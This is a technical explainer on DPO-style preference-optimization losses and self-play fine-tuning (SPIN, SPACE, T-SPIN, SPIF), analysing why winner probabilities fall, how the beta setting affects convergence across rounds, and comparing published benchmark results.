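During DPO training, the probabilities of the winners and losers often both fall, even though the loss keeps improving. A small example shows how this is possible. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a reference model that gives the winner a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.1. The table adds two possible outcomes of training and the value of each loss at $\beta=1$.

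| Policy | Winner | Loser | All other responses | DPO | Binary | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| Winner rises | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 1.12 |

DPO gives both outcomes the same loss because the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's grew by a factor of five in each. In the first outcome, most of the lost probability went to responses outside the pair. The binary losses are clearly lower for the second outcome, although even they fall slightly in the first.

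The gradients differ in the same way. Suppose the winner's implicit reward has dropped to $-1$ and the loser's to $-3$. DPO pushes the winner up and the loser down with the same weight, 0.12. The plain binary loss pushes the winner up with a weight of 0.73 and the loser down with a weight of only 0.05, so it counteracts any further drop in the winner's reward.

Chen, He and colleagues attribute the falling probability to this relative scoring. As evidence, they report that when they trained on the same data with each loss, the winners' likelihood fell under DPO and rose under NCA, for both pairs and rated responses. But relative scoring only explains why the loss permits a fall, so something else must cause it.

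One candidate is similarity between the two responses, an explanation that Razin and colleagues put forward in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition for it. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights with which the loss pushes the winner up and the loser down. For a small step on one pair, the winner's log-probability changes at the rate

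$$d_w\|g_w\|^2-d_l\,(g_w\cdot g_l).$$

The first term is the direct push on the winner, and the second is the side effect of pushing the loser down. DPO has $d_w=d_l$, so the winner falls when the length of $g_l$ times the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds the length of $g_w$. If the cosine is 0.8 and $g_l$ is 1.5 times as long as $g_w$, the product is 1.2 times the length of $g_w$, so the winner falls. In this example, $d_w/d_l$ would have to be between 1.2 and about 1.9 to lower the loser without lowering the winner.

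Similarity is not enough, since the loser's gradient must also be longer. Gradients tend to be longer for text to which the model assigns low probability, so fine-tuning the reference model on the winners and taking the losers from a weaker model should make the problem worse. Chen, Wu and colleagues found positive cosines throughout their runs with Pythia, Mistral and Qwen models. Their runs with a binary loss mostly stayed within the required range of weights, while their DPO runs often did not.

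Won and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. They normalize the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into a distribution. They argue that if this distribution is more spread out than the reference model, training smooths the policy and moves probability away from its peaks, where the winners usually are. For the UltraFeedback dataset, they estimated an entropy of 464 to 696 nats, depending on $\beta$, compared with 375 for the reference model. For Magpie-Pro, the estimates were 694 to 882, compared with 418. The winners' log-probability fell during DPO on both datasets.

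They also built a variant of DPO that raises the winner's log-probability while lowering or holding the loser's. With Mistral 7B, it did better than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, it won 24.0% of comparisons after training on one dataset, against 25.4% to 30.0% for DPO at four values of $\beta$. After training on a second dataset, it won 19.6%, within DPO's range for that dataset. A falling winner probability may therefore be harmless, or even useful, for general instruction following. The entropy explanation has weaker support, because the argument linking entropy to smoothing is qualitative and the entropy estimates are noisy.

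With synthetic losers, the average log-probability of winners can be lower at the optimum than under the reference model, even without smoothing. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy generates A 99.4% of the time. Because half of the winners are B or C, their average log-probability falls from $-1.25$ under the reference model to $-4.62$ under this policy. If the reference model already matches the winner distribution, any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of fresh winners. These calculations follow from the formula for the optimum and do not come from a published source. In such cases, a fall on held-out winners is a sign that the policy is moving toward an overshooting target. Switching to a different loss with the same target will not fix this.

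### Changing DPO to protect the winner

The simplest remedy adds a weighted supervised fine-tuning loss on the winners to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues point out that at the common settings of $\beta=0.1$ and a weight of 1, the fine-tuning term pushes up the winner's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO term. In their two-response case, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, while a weight of 10 moved the policy far from the reference model. With synthetic losers, the added term pulls the policy back from the overshoot because its own optimum is the winner distribution.

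Another variant, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the winner's probability drops below its value under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that driving the loser's probability to zero still minimizes the loss, whatever nonzero probability the winner has.

Their own method, bounded DPO, replaces the loser's probability with a mixture:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\lambda\,\pi(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

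The mixture can't drop below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, which limits how much suppressing the loser can reduce the loss. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the loss starts at 0.69. It is 0.74 for the outcome in which both probabilities fall and 0.30 for the outcome in which the winner rises. Cho and colleagues prove that the winner keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability as long as the loss never increases. Their proof covers only a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

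Bounded DPO also does not have the density-ratio optimum. It scores a response differently depending on whether the response is the winner or the loser, so the model no longer fits the log-odds with a single scoring function. The formula for $\pi^*$ therefore doesn't apply.

Chen, Wu and colleagues keep the loss but rescale its gradients. Their method, reward calibration, sets $d_w/d_l$ to the ratio of the gradient lengths, $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is the middle of the required range on a logarithmic scale. It estimates the lengths from the last layer only, and with it, training Mistral 7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11. Rescaling winners and losers differently changes where their gradients balance, so this method moves the optimum too.

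### Results for InfoNCA and NCA

In experiments published in 2024, Chen, He and colleagues first trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on the rated UltraFeedback responses. NCA scored 7.52 on MT-bench, between DPO with one pair per prompt (7.34) and InfoNCA (7.63). In direct comparisons with that DPO model, NCA won 59.4% and InfoNCA 56.9%. DPO with the best response paired against each of the other three won 58.1%, so on this measure it did about as well as the losses that use all four responses at once. Removing the reference model and using $\beta\log\pi$ as the score had a much larger effect than changing the form of the loss. It lowered the MT-bench score from 7.63 to 4.65 for InfoNCA and from 7.52 to 5.82 for NCA.

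The gap between the two losses was larger in mathematics and coding. These tests used UltraInteract, a dataset of judged pairs for reasoning tasks, with $\beta=0.1$ for both losses. The table shows scores in percent.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Average of eight | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HumanEval (code) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
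| Mistral 7B | MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral 7B | SVAMP (word problems) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Average of eight | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | HumanEval (code) | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | MATH | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | SVAMP (word problems) | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |

Chen, He and colleagues suggest that NCA does better here because the winner is often the correct answer, so lowering its probability is harmful. The results fit this explanation, but the 7B model's large gain may have another cause. Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned the 8×7B model on the UltraInteract winners before preference training, but not the 7B model. Because NCA raises the winners' probability, part of its ten-point lead over DPO on the 7B model may be ordinary imitation, and there is no run with fine-tuning alone to check this. About 86% of the 7B model's total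 gain also came from two sets of elementary word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. In the more informative 8×7B comparison, NCA raised the average by 1.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 6.2.

The 2026 comparison by Chen, Wu and colleagues does not show a consistent winner. It includes DIL-BCE, the plain binary loss with $\beta=1$. The models were trained on judged pairs from UltraFeedback, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks.

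| Loss | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 44.8 |
| DPO with reward calibration | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.4 | 43.7 |
| DIL-BCE with reward calibration | 36.3 | 45.1 |

DPO's low average on Mistral looks like a failed run or a fault in the evaluation. Its scores on three benchmarks were near chance and identical to those of another method in the study, yet it solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, about as many as the successful runs. On Qwen, DPO did slightly better than the binary loss. DIL-BCE also has no adjustable $\beta$, so the two methods differ in more than the form of the loss.

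### The normalization problem

The ranking loss determines the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant can be chosen so that the policy's probabilities sum to one. The binary loss fixes the constant too, because its optimal score is exactly $\log(p/q)$. To have that score, the policy would have to equal $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p/q)^{1/\beta}$ without any normalization. When the reference model generates the rejected responses and $\beta=1$, this expression is $p$, which sums to one. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.5$, it sums to 1.44, so no policy can have the optimal scores.

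Zheng and colleagues deal with this in Direct Discriminative Optimization by multiplying the loser term by a weight $\kappa$. The best score then becomes $\log(p/q)-\log\kappa$. When the losers come from the reference model, the policy is properly normalized if

$$\kappa=\left(\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-1/\beta}\,p(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}\right)^{\beta}.$$

In the example, the binary loss has the same optimum as DPO when its weight is 1.2 at $\beta=0.5$ or 1.74 at $\beta=0.1$. At either $\beta$, any other weight makes the optimum a compromise that the simple formula does not describe. With a weight of 1 at $\beta=0.1$, minimizing the binary loss numerically gives a policy of about $(0.79,\,0.21,\,0.00)$, compared with $(0.994,\,0.006,\,0.000)$ for DPO. Switching from DPO to an unweighted binary loss at the same $\beta$ can therefore make the target much milder. A developer might then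 credit the form of the loss with an improvement that a larger $\beta$ would also have brought.

Nobody can compute $\kappa$ for real data, so Zheng and colleagues searched for it, typically between 0.5 and 50. A wide range of values improved their image generators. For language models, the correct weight also depends on the prompt, so no single value suits every prompt. The same problem appears at $\beta=1$ if the rejected samples come from any model other than the reference, such as a smaller one.

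NCA has the same limitation. Its convergence proof defines the policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{\hat r}$, which agrees with the implicit reward only at $\beta=1$. Chen, He and colleagues ran their experiments at $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, so the proof does not cover the runs that gave the good results.

### Density-ratio methods for judged responses

Several newer methods also learn a density ratio but try to make the policy match the winner distribution $p$ itself, without assuming that a Bradley-Terry model describes the judge. They are mainly useful for judged data. When synthetic losers are drawn independently, the Bradley-Terry form follows from Bayes' rule, so the assumption is harmless.

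Higuchi and Suzuki proposed direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) in 2025. It assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the winner and loser distributions,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=a\,p+(1-a)\,q,$$

with the same share $a$ for every prompt. The ratio $q/p$ is then $(\pi_{\text{ref}}/p-a)/(1-a)$. DDRO puts the policy in the place of $p$ and trains the resulting ratio to distinguish losers from winners. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the policy converges to $p$ as the numbers of winners $N$ and losers $M$ grow, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N+1/\sqrt M$. In practice, however, the gradients spike, and the version that people train includes a stabilizing function that the proof does not cover.

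Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, trace the spikes to the ratio $q/p$, which has no upper limit. They keep the mixture assumption but use $p/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can't exceed $1/a$. With $T=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, their loss for one winner and one loser is

$$-\log\sigma(T_w)-a\log\sigma(-T_w)-(1-a)\log\sigma(-T_l).$$

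This formula gives the plain binary loss at $a=0$ and the pairwise NCA loss at $a=\tfrac12$, both with $\beta=1$. Each loss is appropriate when the mixture assumption holds at its value of $a$. If the reference model generates two responses and a judge picks the better one, the winners and losers together are samples from the reference model, so the assumption holds exactly with $a=\tfrac12$ and NCA's target is right. If the reference model generates only the losers, $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the assumption requires $a=0$. NCA then learns $\log\big(2p/(p+q)\big)$ instead of $\log(p/q)$, so the plain binary loss is the better choice.

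Takahashi and colleagues prove convergence to $p$ at the same rate as DDRO, but with a much smaller constant. DDRO's bound contains the inverse square of the smallest nonzero probability that $p$ assigns to any response, which is enormous for long texts. But both bounds limit the squared difference between two probabilities, which is tiny whenever both probabilities are tiny. For responses of hundreds of tokens, a small error by this measure is therefore little evidence that the policy is good.

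The experiments tested the method on judged responses, with three runs per setting. The first dataset has one labeled response per prompt, so DPO, which needs pairs, can't use it. The second has a winner and a loser for every prompt. Another baseline, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), learns from single labeled responses, as the method does. The numbers are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

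| Model | Data | KTO | DDRO | Relative ratio | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | One response per prompt | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | One response per prompt | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Pairs | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | Pairs | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pairs | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

The relative ratio performed better than DDRO on unpaired data and about the same on paired data. It performed worse than DPO on Qwen models but better on Llama models.

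Bregman ratio matching is a more general framework. A Bregman divergence measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent line, and it is zero only when the estimated ratio equals the true one. Different convex functions therefore give different losses with the same ideal solution. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kim and colleagues applied this framework to preference pairs in 2025, in a method called Bregman Preference Optimization. The method's main result is that DPO is the logistic member of a family that also includes older estimators, such as least-squares fitting of the ratio. The method needs pairs, and Takahashi and colleagues note that it has no guarantee of statistical consistency.

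The convex function determines how much each error counts. The logistic function limits the weight of any response to 1, but in the least-squares loss that Chen, Wu and colleagues tested, a winner's weight is $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is about $10^{13}$ at a log-ratio of 30. Log-ratios of this size are possible in long responses, so the logistic function is the safer starting point.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the framework to single tokens. They assume a Bradley-Terry model for the next token after each partial response and prove that, under this assumption and with a flexible enough model, minimizing the loss gives the best policy at every token. They report better alignment, stability and diversity than with methods that score whole responses. Bayes' rule doesn't justify the assumption when the losers are synthetic, because knowing which source wrote a response doesn't tell us that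 each of its tokens is better than the corresponding token of the other response.

### Which loss to use

For most runs with synthetic losers, the ranking loss is the better default. It has a known optimum for any $\beta$, any reference model and any independent source of losers, and it needs no extra weight for each prompt. But it requires a winner and a loser for the same prompt, so a developer who has winners for some prompts and losers for others has to use a binary loss.

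The binary loss is most justified when the reference model generates the losers and $\beta=1$. Both losses then have the winner distribution as their optimum, and the binary loss also keeps each winner's probability stable during training. This suits mathematics and code, where the winner is often a correct answer that the model should keep generating. At a smaller $\beta$, a fair test also has to search over the loser weight, and it should include DPO at several values of $\beta$. Otherwise, it compares the losses' target distributions rather than the losses themselves.

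## Setting β and repeating the training with fresh losers

After a round of DPO, the losers in the dataset come from the policy as it was before training. A developer can sample new ones from the trained policy, train again, and repeat this for several rounds. β then determines both how far each round's target is from the current policy and whether the rounds converge, because if one round overshoots the winner distribution, the next has to move the policy back.

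### How SPIN works

SPIN repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes one response to each prompt in a fine-tuning dataset.
2. This response becomes the loser, and the dataset's own response is the winner.
3. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with a frozen copy of the current model as the reference.
4. The trained model becomes the new reference and the new source of losers.

The winners stay the same in every round. Chen, Deng and colleagues took theirs from 50,000 conversations in UltraChat, a dataset written by ChatGPT, so the winners are curated model outputs, not human text. From the second round on, they also reused the pairs from the previous round. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat.

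| Round | β | Learning rate | Pairs | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 58.14 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 60.80 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 62.12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 62.97 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 63.16 |

DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 raised the same starting model's score to 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round. About 78% of SPIN's total gain came from two benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while the scores on MMLU and Winogrande fell slightly. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and a sixth of that time went to generating the losers.

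Chen, Deng and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching a limit. This is hard to judge because they cut the learning rate to a fifth in round 3 and multiplied β by 50 in round 4. Both adjustments make the model change less, whether or not it could still improve.

### How the gap changes from round to round

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of a round. It is both the reference and the loser source, so the exact optimum of the round is $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,(p/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and subtracting $\log p$ gives

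$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{p}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_t}{p}+\text{constant}.$$

Each round multiplies the log-ratio of policy to winner distribution by the same number, apart from normalization.

| β | Multiplier per round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −9 | −729 |

At β = 5, the policy needs about ten rounds to close 90% of the gap to $p$. At β = 1, it reaches $p$ in one round. Between 0.5 and 1, it overshoots $p$ in every round, but by less each time. At β = 0.5, it never converges. In the three-response example, it goes from $(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$ to $(0.69,\,0.25,\,0.06)$ in the first round and back to $(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$ in the second. At β = 0.1 in the same example, the policy almost always produces A after one round and C after two.

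Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove convergence for β of at least 1. They show that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\le\left(1-\frac1\beta\right)\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

Writing out the left side gives $(1-1/\beta)$ times the old divergence plus $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $(p/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$ over samples from $\pi_t$. When β is at least 1, this power function is concave, so $Z \le 1$ by Jensen's inequality and $\log Z \le 0$. When β is below 1, the function is convex and the argument fails. The bound can be loose. At β = 2 it guarantees that the divergence falls by at least half, but in the three-response example the divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.05.

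The recurrence extends the range of convergence down to β = 0.5 when the distributions give every response a nonzero probability. Neither result applies to the first three rounds of SPIN, which used β = 0.1 and produced nearly all of its gains.

### Why runs with a small β can still converge

The recurrence assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum. If a round covers only a fraction $s$ of the distance from the current policy to that optimum, measured in log-probabilities, the multiplier becomes $1-s/\beta$. (This calculation and the ones below about damping and traits are not from a published source.) At β = 0.1, a round that covers 10% of the distance lands exactly on $p$, and repeated rounds converge as long as each covers less than 20%. A small β with little training can therefore have the same effect as a large β with a lot of training.

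Real rounds probably stop early. SPIN's first round consisted of about 1,560 updates at a very low learning rate. The gradient of the logistic loss also shrinks as the policy separates the winner from the loser. At β = 0.1, a log-ratio gap of 50 reduces a pair's weight to 0.007, and for a 200-token response that is an average change of only a quarter of a nat per token. When Li and colleagues ran SPIN, the size of the gradient fell from about $10^4$ to about $10^{-4}$ within a round.

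Reusing the previous round's losers also helps. Losers then come from an equal mixture of $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t-1}$. For policies close to $p$, the recurrence for this mixture implies that exactly solved rounds at β = 0.1 enlarge the gap by a factor of about 2.2 per round, compared with 9 when all losers are new. Convergence still requires a β above 0.5.

A developer can estimate the multiplier by counting a visible trait. Suppose 40% of the winners contain a section heading, but only 10% of the model's responses do. If the model's share rises to 80% after one round, its odds of including a heading have gone from one sixth of the winners' odds to six times them. The multiplier for this trait is −1, and another similar round would return the share to about 10%. Moving half as far in log-odds would have brought the share to 40%. Raising β or saving an earlier checkpoint can reduce the movement.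 Other traits may need a different correction, so tracking several is useful.

### Overshooting targets for image models

The clearest benefit from an overshooting target comes from image generation. In Direct Discriminative Optimization, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned trained image generators in several rounds, each taking less than 1% of the original training time. As in SPIN, the model from the previous round was both the reference and the source of losers. Without guidance, their diffusion models reached Fréchet inception distances (which compare the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better) of 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, better than the earlier EDM diffusion models.

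At the small β of these runs, a model that exactly reached a round's target would produce too little variety, which the Fréchet distance penalizes. The good scores therefore suggest that the models never reached that target. The overshooting target gave the training a useful direction, and early stopping determined how far the models moved. Language model developers have no measure of distance to the winner distribution that takes as little compute, which makes the same strategy riskier for text.

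### Fresh losers after every update

Rounds can also be as short as a single update. Goodfellow analysed this case for noise-contrastive estimation with the binary loss and called it self-contrastive estimation. After every step, a copy of the model replaces the noise distribution. As in the analysis of fresh losers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the losers' contribution to the gradient averages to zero, leaving half the gradient of maximum likelihood on the winners. For DPO, the factor is $\beta/2$. If the reference is also a fresh copy, this result is exact for any $\beta$, which then only scales the learning rate.

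In this limit, self-play is supervised fine-tuning with extra noise, because the losers' contribution averages to zero but isn't zero in each update. The losers change the average direction of training only if they are kept for more than one update. Keeping them too long, however, limits the improvement. In SPIN's first round, most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and training for more epochs on the same losers never matched the second round's scores.

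The value of the objective also stops measuring progress, because it starts each step at the same number, $\log 2$ for DPO, however good the model has become. A developer who often refreshes the losers has to use another measure of progress, such as the likelihood of held-out winners.

Self-play resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), but a GAN's generator and classifier are two separate networks. Within a round, SPIN trains only a classifier, whose score is the log-ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. The trained model then becomes the generator, whereas a GAN trains its generator on the classifier's output.

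Goodfellow also points out that the existing theory does not guarantee convergence for GANs with real neural networks, because their alternating updates might make them oscillate. SPIN avoids this risk within a round, because the losers are fixed and training minimizes an ordinary loss, but the risk returns between rounds, as the case of β = 0.5 shows.

### Fresh losers with a fixed reference

Another option is to refresh the losers but keep the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference throughout. If the policy converges, it converges to $p^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$, normalized. β therefore determines the endpoint, whereas with a moving reference the endpoint is always $p$ and β affects how fast the policy approaches it and whether it gets there. At β = 0.1, the exponents are 0.91 for the winner distribution $p$ and 0.09 for the reference. At β = 5, they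 are 0.17 and 0.83.

Whether the policy reaches this endpoint depends on how often the developer refreshes the losers. (This result is again a calculation from the formula for the optimum, and no published experiment tests it.) If every round reaches its exact optimum, the distance from the endpoint in log-probabilities is multiplied by $-1/\beta$, so the rounds converge only for β above 1. At β = 0.1, each round would make the distance ten times larger. If a round covers only a fraction $s$ of the way, the multiplier is

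$$1-s\left(1+\frac1\beta\right),$$

and at β = 0.1 the rounds converge as long as $s$ is below about 18%. A fixed reference thus needs frequent refreshing, ideally with losers sampled during training, and offers no protection against oscillation when the rounds are long. Its advantage is that the policy keeps some of the original model's behavior, which is useful if the winners cover only part of what the model should be able to do.

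### Does the SPIN objective become empty?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, give another explanation for instability over rounds. As the model improves, the losers it generates come to resemble the winners. If a loser is identical to its winner, the two implicit rewards cancel, and the loss is $\log 2$ for any policy. They conclude that any policy then minimizes the SPIN objective, so training can drift.

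This is correct for a pair of identical texts, but two samples from the same distribution are rarely the same text. Suppose the model has reached $p$, and take two different responses $a$ and $b$. Each is now equally likely to be the winner, so a score difference of $t$ costs on average

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(t)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-t).$$

This is 0.69 at $t=0$ and 1.13 at $t=2$. Its only minimum is at $t=0$, so the current model is the best policy. In Theorem 5.2, Chen, Deng and colleagues prove this for every convex, decreasing loss. The objective is constant only if all the pairs are identical.

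A weaker form of the claim holds at a small β. At β = 0.1, a log-ratio gap of 2 raises the average loss by only 0.005, so the loss constrains the policy only weakly. Real datasets add noise because each pair appears with only one label. Once the sources match, these labels are random, and a model that keeps training on them fits the noise. That could make scores fall in late rounds even though the objective has a clear minimum.

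SPACE replaces the ranking loss with the binary loss at β = 1 and uses the previous model as both the reference and the source of losers. With these choices, the binary loss needs no correction for normalization, so the exact optimum of every round is $p$. Even when the winner and loser are identical, the loss has a minimum at a log-ratio of zero.

The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat prompts and five rounds of two epochs each. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

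| Starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SPIN | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Mistral 7B | SPACE | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | SPIN | 44.9 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | SPACE | 44.9 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 49.0 |

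SPACE improved in every round, while SPIN peaked in the third. But on the fine-tuned model, SPIN did much worse in this comparison than in its original paper, which used the same starting model. On the six benchmarks that both papers report, SPIN gained at most 3.8 points in this comparison and finished with a gain of 2.8. In the original paper it gained 5.0 points, more than SPACE's 4.3. The original run became gentler toward the end, with a lower learning rate and then a much larger β, which may be why its scores did not fall.

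The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss's form, because SPACE always has β = 1 and SPIN's recipe mostly uses 0.1. At β = 1, SPIN has the same exact target as SPACE, so running it with that value would show how much of the stability comes from the binary loss.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried more losers per winner. On the base Mistral model, using three losers instead of one raised the first round's average from 50.2 to 51.3, but by the third round both settings scored the same. Generation and training also took almost three times as long with three losers. Using the extra time for more rounds with one loser per winner gave better results.

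### A separate coefficient for the reference

In DPO, β multiplies both the policy's log-probability and the reference model's. The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho has suggested giving the reference its own coefficient. With $\gamma$ for this coefficient, the score becomes $\beta\log\pi-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Repeating the derivation of the optimum for a self-play round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto p^{\,1/\beta}\,\pi_t^{\,(\gamma-1)/\beta}.$$

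Ordinary SPIN sets $\gamma=\beta$. Setting $\gamma=1$ instead removes the previous policy from the target, so every round has the same target, $p^{1/\beta}$, regardless of the starting policy. The rounds no longer oscillate, and β only controls how sharp the target is. At β = 0.5, the target in the three-response example is $(0.66,\,0.24,\,0.11)$ in every round. Matching $p$ still requires β = 1.

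A practical drawback of this choice is that the scores are not zero at the start of a round when the two coefficients differ. Suppose the loser's log-probability under the model is 30 nats higher than the winner's. With β = 0.5 and $\gamma=1$, the winner's starting score is 15 higher than the loser's, and the pair's weight in the gradient is about $3\times10^{-7}$. The pairs in which the winner's probability most needs to rise would therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

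At the other extreme, T-SPIN removes the reference altogether, so $\gamma=0$. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, motivate this by a mismatch they observed in SPIN. For nearly half of the pairs, the winner had the higher implicit reward but the lower log-probability, and a model generates text according to its log-probabilities. T-SPIN scores a response by $\log\pi$ alone. Its loss has two terms, with $y_0$ standing for a response that the initial model wrote before the first round:

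$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)-0.1\,\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_0\mid x)}\right).$$

The second term, which starts in round 2, trains the model to prefer its recent responses to its earliest ones. It is meant to keep the objective meaningful when winners and recent losers become hard to tell apart.

In theory, removing the reference makes the rounds less stable. Without the second term, the exact optimum of a round is proportional to $p/\pi_t$. In the three-response example, the policy then moves from $(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$ to $(0.56,\,0.33,\,0.11)$ and returns to its starting point in the next round. If the losers already match $p$, the first term is lowest when all responses are equally likely, so the next round moves the policy away from the winner distribution, which does not happen in SPIN.

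In the experiments, however, T-SPIN did better than SPIN. Five rounds of T-SPIN raised the fine-tuned Mistral model's average over ten benchmarks from 38.6 to 43.5. SPIN peaked at 41.1 in the third round and ended at 40.6, and supervised fine-tuning on four times as many winners reached 42.0. T-SPIN without its second term reached 41.8, and a version that kept the reference model did worse than the full method in every round. More than half of T-SPIN's gain came from one benchmark, IFEval, where the score rose from 2.8% to 31.1%.

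One possible explanation is that T-SPIN stops pushing a pair apart early. Once a winner is 5 nats more likely than its loser, the pair's weight is only 0.007, and the lead carries over to the next round. In SPIN, moving the reference resets all implicit rewards to zero, so every round starts at full strength. This would also fit the contrast with InfoNCA and NCA, whose scores dropped sharply without a reference. Those runs used a β of 0.01, at which a pair keeps its weight until the gap is a hundred times larger.

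### Bounding the reward with a squared loss

Li and colleagues limit the reward directly. They describe self-play as adversarial imitation learning, in which a policy imitates an expert while a reward function is trained to distinguish them. A penalty on the reward determines which distance between the policy and the expert training minimizes. SPIN has no such penalty, so its rewards can grow without limit. They add a penalty based on the squared reward, which corresponds to a χ² divergence, a measure of distance built from squared differences in probability.

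The resulting method, SPIF, pulls the implicit reward of winners toward 0.5 and that of losers toward −0.5 with a squared loss. For a single response, the best reward is

$$\hat r=\frac12\cdot\frac{p-\pi_t}{p+\pi_t}.$$

A response that is twice as likely among winners as among losers gets a reward of 0.17, and one that is a hundred times as likely gets 0.49. The corresponding DPO rewards would be 0.69 and 4.6. If a response never appears among the losers, its reward is 0.5, whereas DPO has no finite optimum.

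Even with a bounded reward, the policy can move far from the previous one. The experiments used β = 0.001, so a reward of 0.5 allows a log-ratio of 500. SPIF therefore also penalizes the squared log-ratio between the new and old policies. With the published objective and settings, this penalty limits the log-ratio to about 1 per round, and near $p$, solving a round exactly would halve the remaining gap. SPIF would then converge at a β where SPIN's multiplier is −999. The penalty as derived in an appendix has an extra factor of β², which would make it negligible, so this conclusion depends on which version the code uses. In an ablation with the 4B Qwen3 model, removing the penalty lowered the average on four benchmarks from 66.7 to 66.0.

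The main comparison covers three rounds on 50,000 UltraChat examples, with five random seeds. The scores are averages over the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Start | Fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
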